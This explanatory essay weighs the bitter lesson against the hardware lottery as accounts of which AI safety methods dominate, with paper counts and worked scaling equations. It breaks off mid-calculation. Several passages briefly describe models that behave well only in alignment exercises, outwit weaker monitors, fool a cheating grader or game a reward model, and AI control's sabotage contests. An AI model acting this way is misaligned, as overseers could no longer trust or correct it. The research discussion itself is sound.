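# The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery as explanations for which AI safety methods dominate

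## Two explanations of why a research method wins

AI safety research looks for ways to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The most widely used of its many methods mostly turn more computing power into better scores. Two ideas from the history of AI could explain this. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in 2019 that general methods that make use of growing computation win in the long run over methods built on human knowledge, which he called the bitter lesson. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term hardware lottery for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is superior. Neither was writing about safety, but anyone deciding which safety methods to fund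 needs to know which explanation applies to a method's lead. The bitter lesson would be a reason to fund the leading method, while the hardware lottery would be a reason to look at methods that lost.

### Neural networks, chips and scaling

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training runs examples through the network, measures its error (the loss) and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation works out those shifts. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. Each entry in the third grid can be computed independently of the others, so a machine that does thousands of small calculations at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time.

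An ordinary processor (CPU) can follow almost any instructions but carries out only a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed for video games and film, performs many identical simple operations in parallel. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are even more specialised, designed mainly for matrix multiplication.

The transformer is the network design behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, each token draws on the tokens before it, weighted by relevance. During training, the transformer processes a whole passage at once, almost entirely by matrix multiplication, so it suits GPUs very well. The LSTM, an older design for text, has to process the passage one token at a time.

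Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in money or in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out, the similar abbreviation FLOPS, operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware instead. For a model with $N$ parameters and $T$ training tokens, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives the usual approximation

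$$C \approx 6NT.$$

Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and about four more operations in the backward pass. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

Loss falls fairly regularly as compute grows. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the pattern as a power law in model size, data and compute, so long as nothing else is the bottleneck. For compute, the law is $L \approx aC^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. Small differences in $\alpha$ have large effects as compute grows. A thousandfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 29% if $\alpha$ is 0.05 and by 50% if it is 0.1. The exact form of the law may partly reflect how researchers fit their curves, but the general pattern has held up well. The exponent varies with network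 design. Transformers gain more from extra parameters than LSTMs do, because they make better use of long passages of text.

### The safety methods

A safety method is compute-friendly if its measured results keep improving as developers spend more compute on it. These are the methods to which people apply the two explanations:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the model towards answers which that network scores highly. With AI feedback, another model does the comparing.
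- Adversarial training: people or programs hunt for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers then train it to behave properly on them.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who could not easily settle it alone.
- Sparse autoencoders: an extra network re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches a concept people recognise.
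- Probes: small classifiers that predict one property, such as whether a statement is false, from a model's internal activity.
- Reading a model's written reasoning: a person or another model checks the steps that the model writes out before it answers.
- Formal verification: a mathematical proof that a system meets an exact specification for every input in a stated range.

### Sutton's argument

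In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) observed that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, while researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. With a fixed amount, building in expert knowledge is nearly the only way to improve a method. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Sutton argued that building in knowledge hinders this progress because it takes up researchers' time and tends to complicate a method so that extra computation helps it less.

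Sutton supports this with four examples. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, except that the programs also played against themselves to learn which positions lead to a win. In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, but they lost to others who used statistical models and much more computation. Computer vision researchers first relied on edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features, but later replaced them all with deep neural networks.

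Sutton calls a method general if it contains little knowledge of the particular problem and keeps improving with more computation, even when computation is already plentiful. He names two classes, search and learning. Generality is a matter of degree, though. The vision networks in his own example still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image and so builds in some human knowledge about images. The methods that relied on more computation also won in all four histories, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often such methods lose.

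Language models only partly fit the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel said that people cite Sutton's essay to justify scaling them up. Sutton replied that language models do use massive computation, up to the limits of the text on the internet, but that they are also a way of putting in human knowledge and improve as more of it is added, which is the habit he had warned against. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and would consider that another instance of the lesson. Patel objected that one could start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that this is because people get locked into it. He also called the lesson an observation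 about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70.

Sutton's position had changed little by May 2026. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), language models are both an example of the essay's thesis and a counterexample to it, and Sutton told his audience that it remains to be seen whether something else will supersede them.

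Others trace the difficulty to the data. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts), Anna Rogers argues that the analogy with games is misleading, because a chess program can generate as much data as it needs by playing, whereas text exists only because people wrote it. She attributes language models' success to the scale of human writing as well as to computation. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* accepts this dependence on human writing and defends it on the grounds that imitating people takes vastly less computation than learning everything from scratch.

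The same ambiguity applies to safety methods. RLHF can use a great deal of compute, but the preferences it trains towards come from people, so it falls on both sides of Sutton's distinction. AI feedback removes most of the human comparisons but still depends on human judgement, since somebody chooses what the judging model should look for. So I think anyone who appeals to the bitter lesson in support of either method needs some evidence that its results keep improving with compute and that human input is not what limits them.

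### Hooker's argument

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) starts from the paradox that machine-learning researchers mostly ignore hardware, although it has often decided which of their ideas succeed. An idea needs several things to go right at once, and the lack of a suitable machine or programming language is enough to make it fail.

Hooker's earliest case is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a machine that could in theory carry out any computation. Babbage never built it, partly because he had difficulty making precise enough parts. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas, such as conditional branching, about a century later, when they had the electronics to show that the ideas worked. The case is good evidence that a sound idea can fail for lack of suitable parts, but weaker evidence of a lottery, because Hooker names no inferior rival that won instead.

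Symbolic AI is a closer fit. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers tried to write down knowledge as facts and if-then rules. The field's favoured languages, LISP and Prolog, handled logical expressions well but made neural networks cumbersome to program. Hooker concludes that the long popularity of symbolic AI "cannot easily be seen as independent" of how well these languages suited it. Hooker is right to be careful, because the influence also ran the other way. John McCarthy designed LISP for symbolic work.

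Her modern example is the capsule network, an image recognition design that its inventors hoped would better handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. Paul Barham and Michael Isard found in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker takes no position on whether capsule networks are the better idea, so the example shows that hardware was an obstacle to them, but not whether anyone lost much as a result.

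The economics of chips make such obstacles hard to remove. According to Hooker, a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to produce, and it makes money only if the use for it lasts more than three years. Designers therefore optimise for models that already have customers.

Hooker responds to Sutton directly in the 2025 lecture slides *The changing space of optimization*. Small models often outperform much larger ones, and models of a given size have improved steadily over time, so size alone explains performance poorly. This is evidence against the slogan that scale is all one needs. It is weaker evidence against Sutton, who was writing about computation in general, because a small model can still use a lot of computation. Hooker also suggests that companies prefer scaling because its gains are predictable and fit into quarterly plans, a reason for dominance that has little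 to do with merit or chips.

### One event, two readings

Both authors rely most on the same event, the rise of deep neural networks. Hooker dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963, and researchers had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. Wide acceptance took roughly three more decades. She attributes much of the delay to hardware. A CPU exchanges data with its memory through a single narrow channel, and training a network with many layers overloaded it. Several of the special-purpose computers of the 1980s and 1990s favoured LISP and Prolog, and chips made for neural networks never sold well enough to fund a next version. In the 2000s, researchers began training networks on GPUs, which had been developed for video games. In The Indian Express' *'Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans'* (2026), Hooker calls the breakthrough of 2012 a "lucky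 collision" between GPUs and neural networks.

One comparison in her essay suggests the size of the effect. In 2012, a group at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could classify cats. In a paper published a year later, researchers solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. This is the nearest thing to an experiment in either essay, though a loose one, since the later team also had different software and a year of hindsight. It also shows only how much better neural networks ran on GPUs, not how a rival method would have done on chips designed for it.

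Sutton thinks the winning methods in this history had merit that became clear with enough computation, while Hooker thinks unsuitable machines hid that merit for decades. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) present both explanations in *All in on MatMul?*, a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. They write that deep learning may have won fairly by delivering results on big hardware, or that its dominance may be the biggest hardware lottery effect of all.

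Both explanations can be right, because what counts as scaling with compute depends on which machines exist. Suppose two methods gain equally from each useful operation, but the available chips deliver a hundred times as many useful operations per dollar to the first. Their results lie on the same curve when plotted against useful operations, but when they are plotted against dollars, the first method is far ahead and the second appears to have stalled. A researcher with a fixed budget sees only the dollar plot and could sincerely report that the first method scales and the second does not. Both explanations also apply to chess. Sutton presents it as a victory for brute computation and mentions that the winning program had special hardware, while Hooker lists chess among the few tasks prestigious enough for sponsors to pay for such hardware.

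A method that few people have worked on may also appear to scale poorly because it has been badly tuned. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* notes that badly chosen training settings produce a worse scaling law for the same design. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a self-reinforcing loop in which hardware favours certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies build still more specialised chips for them. A method could enter that loop on merit and later stay ahead for other reasons.

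The two explanations differ on what would have happened without GPUs. Sutton's reasoning suggests that some other form of cheaper computation would eventually have made neural networks succeed. The failed chip projects of the 1980s and 1990s suggest that this could have taken a very long time. Hooker admits that there are few data points and that it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of an idea's success on different hardware. Sutton's evidence has the same gap, because a history of winning methods leaves out any that would have scaled well on chips nobody built.

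## Which AI safety methods dominate, and how people explain it

Which safety methods dominate depends on what one counts. Papers are the easiest to count. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were on AI safety, and their share rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the period. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, reports over 2,000 safety papers for 2025 alone, or about 12% of that year's papers. The conferences behind the two figures accepted similar numbers of papers in 2025 (about 20,000 and 18,000), so most of the difference probably comes from the definition of safety. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the robustness of narrower models in a separate class. *Brainrot* includes a wider range of harms, and information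 hazards and discrimination are among the most common topics.

These totals show that the field has grown, but little about its methods. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers methods in more detail. It used a language model to help sort 1,178 safety and reliability papers into eight categories. The papers came from five AI companies and six American universities and were published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on testing and evaluation, and on alignment, which here means further training on examples and on human or AI feedback. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

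This count leaves out system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. It also leaves out work that companies don't publish, which Strauss and colleagues believe is growing. If companies are most secretive about the methods that help their products, the count understates those methods the most.

### Staff, papers and released models

The most detailed breakdown by method is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to the end of November 2025. It divides the field into about 70 research agendas and lists papers and posts for each, usually with a rough estimate of full-time staff. These are some of the larger or more relevant entries:

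| Research agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training on feedback, including RLHF | over 500 | 16 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Red teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 100 or more | 57 |
| Capability evaluations | 100 or more | 34 |
| Classifiers and monitors around a released model | 100 or more | 6 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 | 44 |
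| Reading a model's written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, including formal verification | 10–100 | 5 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 10–50 | 18 |
| Debate | no estimate | 6 |

Post-training, the stage that turns a network that only continues text into an assistant, has by far the most staff, although the figure also covers some closely related work. It has fewer papers than even unlearning, which has at most a tenth as many people. The people who build classifiers and monitors produced at most one listed work for every 17 staff, while those working on sparse autoencoders produced at least one for every two or three. Much of this gap probably exists because a company team that builds a classifier for a product has little need to publish, whereas an academic career depends on publishing.

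Both columns are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each agenda, used only public information, and admits that it mostly captures work that is already easy to write up as a paper, which favours methods with clear, self-contained results. The staff estimate for post-training is too broad, because it includes engineers whose main job is to make a model more useful. At least two works appear twice in the red-teaming list, and a reader found that one of the smaller entries originally gave invented titles for three real papers. Such errors would not erase a gap as large as 44 papers to 6, but small differences in rank mean very little.

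It is harder to count which methods are used in released models. System cards would be the natural source, and Arb Research notes that OpenAI's now run to 60 pages and contain much of the company's public safety work. Developers' safety plans give a more general picture. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan. To prevent misuse, the company trains models to refuse harmful requests, then adds monitoring and limits on who can use dangerous capabilities. To guard against a misaligned model, it relies first on better oversight during training, then on monitoring the model and restricting its access in case that training fails. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, serves mainly to strengthen the other measures.

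A method can have many papers but little practical use. Arb Research lists 18 works on unlearning, but Shah and colleagues write that removing a dangerous capability has so far proved technically elusive, and that it may damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. Sparse autoencoders have the second most papers in the table, after red teaming, but in the same year Google DeepMind announced that its interpretability team was giving them lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks.

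Post-training looks even more dominant among models with downloadable weights. According to Arb Research, Chinese companies often release the weights as soon as post-training ends. A classifier on the developer's servers cannot screen what a model does on someone else's machine, so whatever protection such a model has must come from its training.

Which method leads therefore depends on the measure. Post-training on feedback has the most staff and, as far as one can tell, the most use, while red teaming and sparse autoencoders have the most papers. These counts do not include how much compute a method uses or how its results change with more, so they cannot establish that the leading methods make good use of compute. Each lead may also have a different explanation. A company may adopt post-training because customers want a helpful assistant, while a doctoral student may choose sparse autoencoders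 because a project on them fits into a few months.

### The bitter lesson as advice

People who apply the bitter lesson to AI safety mostly use it to recommend what researchers should do next, and only indirectly to explain which methods already lead. The most direct statement is *The Sweet Lesson*, an online essay which argues that solutions to AI safety should improve with compute. It lists several research programmes that aim at this:

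- In deliberative alignment, developers train a model to reason about written rules before it answers, so that more reasoning should make the answer safer.
- AI control sets a team that tries to get sabotage past the safeguards against a team that tries to stop it. A longer contest should give a more reliable estimate of how often sabotage would succeed.
- Debate should give a judge more reason for confidence as the arguments become longer and deeper.
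- Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes a catastrophe, and the estimate should approach the correct value as compute grows.
- Sparse autoencoders should first learn the features that matter most for reconstructing a model's internal activity, and then add finer ones.
- The theoretical programme that Paul Christiano began at the Alignment Research Center would likewise spend a compute budget on the most important parts of an explanation first.

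*The Sweet Lesson* presents these as aims. More compute helps only if the result a method approaches with unlimited resources is itself safe. A model trained by deliberative alignment might absorb the rules, or it might learn shortcuts that look the same in training. A sparse autoencoder might reconstruct nearly all of a model's activity and still miss the part that produces a dangerous behaviour. The essay therefore proposes that theorists work out what each method would lead to with unlimited resources, and that experimenters check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice.

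One reader proposed RLHF as another example but noted that, as training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure eventually falls. More compute can therefore improve the proxy and harm the target. Another reader asked what was new, since researchers already talk about scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their human supervisors. Scalable oversight methods often improve with compute, but the definition does not require them to.

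Stephen McAleer argues more specifically that alignment training may now need more compute. Brown (2025), in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, presented the argument in McAleer's absence and added some disagreements. According to McAleer, developers used to train a network on text and then add a modest amount of training on examples and human feedback, and alignment was fairly well understood. Newer models also go through reinforcement learning with a great deal of compute, which makes them more capable and more inclined to pursue goals. A little alignment training at the end may no longer be enough, because the model could learn to tell the alignment exercises from real work and behave well only in the exercises. McAleer also expects capable models to outwit the smaller, more trustworthy models that monitor them.

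The proposed remedy is to make alignment part of the expensive reinforcement learning itself. One model, the grader $D$, learns to recognise cheating. Another, the generator $G$, learns to produce behaviour $x$ that the grader misjudges. A simple way to write the contest is

$$\min_D \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\left[\ell\big(D(x),\, y(x)\big)\right],$$

where $y(x)$ is the true answer to whether $x$ is cheating and $\ell$ is the size of the grader's mistake. The generator tries to increase the average mistake and the grader tries to reduce it. More compute allows more rounds, which should leave fewer ways to fool the grader. Developers could then use the grader both to train other models and to monitor them in use.

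The term $y(x)$ is also the weak point, because someone has to know the true answer to train the grader. A grader that is hard to fool when the answer is known may still be easy to fool when nobody knows it. Brown acknowledges this limitation but considers the approach promising. McAleer would use scalable oversight, such as debate, for cases without a known answer, and also wants researchers to deliberately produce misaligned behaviour in high-compute systems to find out whether it comes from exploiting the reward or from long tasks that encourage goal-seeking.

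Brown disagrees on two points. Brown thinks high-compute training makes familiar problems worse but does not necessarily create a new kind of problem. Brown also thinks a weak model may be able to monitor a stronger one, because spotting misconduct is easier than doing the work. If Brown is right about monitoring, a monitor that uses little compute could keep working as models improve, and a safety method would not need compute on the scale of the model it protects.

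McAleer's argument also makes RLHF's lead harder to attribute to the bitter lesson. According to McAleer, developers had usually applied RLHF as a small final step, so it can hardly have become dominant by using vast amounts of compute. The bitter lesson could still explain its lead if developers chose RLHF because they expected it to scale, or if it benefited indirectly from larger base models, but either claim needs evidence beyond the method's popularity.

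In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Khoja (2024) draws a different conclusion. The post accompanies a paper by Richard Ren and co-authors, who found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. Khoja argues that if a safety property will improve anyway as models become more capable, safety researchers should leave it to the people building those models and work on properties that capability leaves unchanged or makes worse. One reason is that safety may get only a small compute budget once AI begins to automate AI research, and that budget would be wasted on making models generally smarter.

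*The Sweet Lesson* cites this argument and distinguishes its own from it. Ren and co-authors are concerned with which problems to choose, whereas the essay is about what solutions should look like. A researcher could follow both by choosing a problem that larger models do not solve and attacking it with a method that improves with compute. Ren and co-authors also consider compute that developers put into making the model more capable, while *The Sweet Lesson* considers compute they put into the safety method. Researchers can easily confuse the two when they test a method only on successively larger models, because its results may improve even if the method has contributed nothing.

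A serious objection to leaving the first group of problems alone is that newer models usually have both greater capabilities and more safety training. If the safety training caused the improvement, abandoning it could make the improvement disappear. A reader raised this under the post, and the reply conceded that the correlations do not establish causes and may change as training methods change. It defended them as a practical starting point for deciding which problems will persist. That seems a fair use of them, though it supports reducing effort on a problem more than stopping altogether.

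### The hardware lottery, mostly implied

The hardware lottery has no equivalent of *The Sweet Lesson*. Writers mostly imply that safety methods lead because they suit today's chips, while arguing about related subjects.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies Hooker's hardware lottery argument to current language models. According to the paper, the transformer suited GPUs well, which attracted better tools, larger experiments and more investment, until its position came to look inevitable. The paper adds that this does not show that the transformer lacked scientific merit or that any alternative was better.

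Researchers develop safety methods for the models that exist, so methods that work on transformers have an advantage over methods that need some other design. A safety method could therefore owe its lead indirectly to the hardware lottery, even if its own calculations are not especially suited to GPUs. This is plausible for methods that read or alter a transformer's internal activity, but less so for debate or for reading a model's written reasoning, which need a model that can produce arguments or explanations in language but do not depend on the network's internal design.

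Arb Research describes a small agenda called High-Actuation Spaces, with between one and ten staff, whose supporters observe that interpretability and much alignment work assume linear algebra on GPUs. If later AI ran on something very different, such as chips modelled on the brain, probes and similar methods might not work. The supporters therefore want a way to infer a system's goals that does not depend on its hardware. Their argument is about future hardware, so it does not show that researchers chose today's methods because of current hardware.

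The clearest evidence that compatibility affects the choice of safety methods comes from Shah and colleagues, who think very powerful AI could arrive by 2030. They want safety measures that Google DeepMind could put in place quickly at any time, so they concentrate on those that fit easily into the way developers already build models. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these would be ready in time. A method can therefore be passed over because it doesn't fit the existing software and training process, even if it would be better given more time. This is close to Hooker's idea of the hardware lottery, except that Google DeepMind makes the choice knowingly and gives a reason for it, which is a good one if time really is short.

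Defenders of the hardware explanation would still have to name a safety method that lost, show that it ran badly on available machines, and give some reason to think it would have done better on others. Without that reason, poor compatibility with hardware explains why a method is inefficient but not why its absence is a loss.

### Taste, careers and quick feedback

Other researchers explain the popularity of methods without appealing to compute or chips. They argue that before a method has produced convincing results, a lab's decision to back it depends heavily on chance, including which ideas appeal to the research leaders and whether a good engineer who is excited about the idea happens to be free. Leaders do not always have much say. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Khoja similarly warns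 that unless the field agrees on how to judge its priorities, "random social accidents", such as what excites a particular grantmaker, will set them.

Interpretability is the usual example. It offers well-defined projects where newcomers can make visible progress within months, while many questions that may matter more for controlling very capable AI are vague and take longer to show results. Critics compare choosing interpretability to looking for lost keys under the streetlight. The work also teaches skills needed for well-paid engineering jobs, which helps explain why young researchers take it up. Some suspect that companies support it partly to recruit engineers, but others who know the companies doubt this.

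Strauss and colleagues put more weight on commercial incentives. They think companies study models before release because that research helps the product, and neglect harms in everyday use because the findings could hurt sales or invite regulation. The pattern in their data is consistent with this explanation, but also with companies simply finding laboratory tests easier to run. Hooker also gives a commercial explanation when she suggests that companies prefer scaling because its gains are predictable. The same preference could extend to safety methods whose scores rise steadily with spending.

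Given these accounts, it is risky to infer much from the fact that popular methods tend to be compute-friendly. According to Silva, 94% of safety papers at the ten conferences rely on automated metrics, which a program can calculate without a person judging each case. A researcher can use such a metric to see within hours whether an idea has helped, and a computer can optimise the score over thousands of attempts. A method that scores well on automated metrics would therefore both attract researchers and improve with compute, even if researchers did not choose it for its use of compute or its fit with GPUs.

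## Predictions on which the two explanations differ

The two explanations make different predictions about how a method's lead would change if, for example, the budget or the chips changed. To state those predictions, we have to separate how much calculation a method needs from how much money each useful calculation costs.

### The cost of reaching a safety level

The cost in dollars of bringing a model to a chosen safety level, such as one failure in a thousand requests, is

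$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{u \times p}.$$

Here $F$ is the number of FLOPs the method needs, and $p$ is the number of FLOPs a dollar would buy if the chip ran at its peak speed. Utilisation, $u$, is the share of that speed the method achieves.

Suppose a dollar buys $10^{18}$ FLOPs at peak speed. A method that needs $10^{22}$ FLOPs and achieves 40% utilisation costs 25,000 dollars. A rival that needs half as many FLOPs but achieves only 0.4% utilisation costs 1.25 million dollars, fifty times as much.

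The bitter lesson concerns how fast $F$ grows as the safety target becomes stricter, and the hardware lottery concerns $u$. The remaining term, $p$, is the same for all methods that use the same chips. Sutton bases the bitter lesson on the falling price of computation, which reduces every method's cost by the same proportion. This changes which method leads only by making larger compute budgets affordable, and at larger budgets differences in how fast $F$ grows matter more.

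*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) makes a similar division for AI in general. Scaling laws describe how results improve with extra computation, while hardware, software and system design change what that computation costs. The division is less clean if utilisation changes with scale. For example, larger matrices often use more of a GPU's capacity, which may be part of why a method's results improve quickly with spending. A plot of results against dollars would then make the method's scaling exponent look better than it is.

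### How both explanations can hold at once

Let $C$ be a compute budget, measured in the useful FLOPs that method A gets from it. Method B fits the hardware badly and gets only $\eta C$ useful FLOPs for the same money. The hardware efficiency factor, $\eta$, is B's utilisation divided by A's. If both failure rates follow power laws, they are

$$\text{A: } aC^{-\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } b(\eta C)^{-\beta},$$

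where $a$ and $b$ set the starting levels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the scaling exponents, which researchers estimate by running each method at several budgets. When $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the two rates are equal at

$$C^* = \left[\frac{b}{a}\,\eta^{-\beta}\right]^{1/(\beta-\alpha)}.$$

A has fewer failures than B below this budget and more above it. For example, if $a = b = 1$, $\alpha = 0.10$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $\eta = 0.01$, then $\eta^{-\beta}$ is $10^{0.3}$, or about 2, and raising it to the power $1/0.05 = 20$ gives $C^* = 10^6$. The table gives failure rates as multiples of A's rate at the starting budget, and its last column shows B after a software improvement raises $\eta$ to 0.1.

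| Budget $C$ | A | B, $\eta = 0.01$ | B, $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

B has the better exponent but looks worse until the budget has grown a millionfold, which would take ten years if budgets grew fourfold every year. A's lead during those years is due to the hardware lottery, because B would be ahead at every budget above 1 if it fitted the hardware as well as A does. The bitter lesson also holds, because the method that makes better use of computation eventually takes the lead.

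The exponents strongly affect how much compute a stricter target requires. To halve its failure rate, A needs about 1,000 times as much compute ($2^{1/0.10}$), while B needs about 100 times as much ($2^{1/0.15}$). Small changes in the exponents also move $C^*$ a long way. If $\beta$ were 0.12 instead of 0.15, the methods would cross at $10^{12}$ instead of $10^6$, which would take twenty years instead of ten. An estimate of when a neglected method will catch up is therefore unreliable unless the exponents are known very precisely.

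If the exponents are equal, the budget cancels out, and the ratio of B's failures to A's is $(b/a)\eta^{-\alpha}$ at every budget. With $a = b$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.10$ and $\eta = 0.01$, B always has 58% more failures than A at the same budget and needs a hundred times the money to match it. More compute reduces both methods' failures but doesn't change their ranking. B can catch up only if someone improves B or the hardware and software it runs on.

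Pure power laws also imply that enough compute would eliminate failures. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to comparing network designs for high-energy physics, adds a floor to its curves, which is the loss that remains however much compute is used. A safety method could have a floor because, for instance, the people who judge its examples make mistakes. If B had a floor of 0.3 in the example above and A had none, B would never catch up, because A would already be down to 0.25 at the point where the curves would otherwise have crossed. The guide also takes each point on a curve from the best settings found at that compute budget, which matters most for neglected, badly tuned methods.

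### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that method A leads and method B is a neglected rival. The two explanations lead to different expectations about four changes.

| Change | If A leads because of the bitter lesson | If A leads because of the hardware lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows | A's lead widens, even when results are plotted against useful FLOPs | A's lead stays the same or shrinks |
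| New hardware or software suits B | B becomes cheaper, but A stays ahead at large budgets | B catches up with A or overtakes it at the same cost |
| B gets a fair trial | B may do well at small budgets but falls behind at larger ones | B matches or beats A for the same number of useful FLOPs |
| The model architecture changes | A keeps its lead, because its advantage is general | A loses ground if the new design or its chips no longer suit it |

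Growth in compute tests the bitter lesson well only if two methods are compared as compute grows. Hooker cites two versions of an image recognition network as an example of diminishing returns. The number of parameters nearly doubled, from 21.8 to 41.1 million, but accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%. A power law with a small exponent would produce diminishing returns, so this example counts against the bitter lesson only if a rival method's returns diminish more slowly.

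A fair trial has to compare the methods at several budgets. In the worked example, a trial at the starting budget alone would show B with twice as many failures as A and would not reveal B's better exponent. If a trial gives both methods the same amount of money to spend on today's GPUs, B keeps its hardware handicap, so a loss for B is only weak evidence that its idea is worse. Giving both the same number of useful FLOPs removes the handicap, but then a win for B doesn't show that anyone should use it on today's chips.

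A change of architecture is the weakest of the four tests. New designs usually have to run on the same GPUs, so a method that leads because it suits GPUs could keep its lead. A method could also lose its lead for a reason unrelated to chips, if it reads a part of the transformer that the new design lacks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion models, which might be better in the long run. If such models replaced transformers, we would learn which safety methods depend on the transformer, but we would still have to measure utilisation to learn which depend on the chip.

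### Other reasons a method might lead

Both explanations may be wrong. A method could dominate because it is commercially useful, because it does well on easy benchmarks, or because it needs little access to models. Any of these could produce results that seem to support the bitter lesson or the hardware lottery.

A company that adopts a safety method for commercial reasons will put more compute and engineering time into it, which improves the method's measured results. Chips may also come to suit the method, since chip designers follow commercial demand. The method would then scale well and run efficiently even if neither property had caused its lead. If a new chip suited a rival method, the leading method would probably keep its lead because customers would still want the product. An observer might then wrongly credit the bitter lesson. One check is whether researchers with nothing to sell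 choose the same method.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method may also seem superior because it suits the tests its field happens to use. They took the scores of 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and ranked the models again using only four tasks at a time. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top three models. The study covered language models and not safety methods, but the same thing could happen wherever a field judges methods by an average over a few tests.

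Extra compute may raise scores on an easy benchmark without making the model safer, and this can look like evidence for the bitter lesson. The choice of benchmark can also bias a comparison between methods. As Dehghani and colleagues point out, a popular method attracts follow-up work, tuning and better settings, all of which improve its results. If the comparison uses the benchmarks on which researchers tuned the popular method, a rival method starts at a disadvantage even with an equal budget. A ranking that holds when the benchmarks change is much better evidence.

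Most researchers outside the large companies can send requests to the strongest models but can't retrain them or inspect their weights, which favours methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. They have to use smaller, downloadable models to test methods that rely on a model's internal activity. The curves for these methods therefore stop at lower budgets, and a reader might mistake the missing data for a failure to scale. If a company then released the weights of a much larger model, these methods might suddenly improve, which could look like the end of a hardware obstacle even though the chips and software had stayed the same.

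### How far one result should move a reader

Both explanations can be true, so it makes little sense to divide 100% between them. It is better to ask a narrower yes-or-no question: would the leading method still lead at today's budgets if its rival fitted the hardware equally well? Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that it would not, which would mean the lead depends on hardware. Engineers then write software that raises the rival's $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and the rival overtakes the leader at the same cost.

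If the lead depends on hardware, the reader might have given this outcome a 50% chance, since the software removes only part of the handicap. If the lead doesn't depend on hardware, the rival could overtake only through a measurement error or a lucky choice of test, which might have a 10% chance. Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's earlier odds by the ratio of these two chances:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.50}{0.10} = \frac{15}{7}.$$

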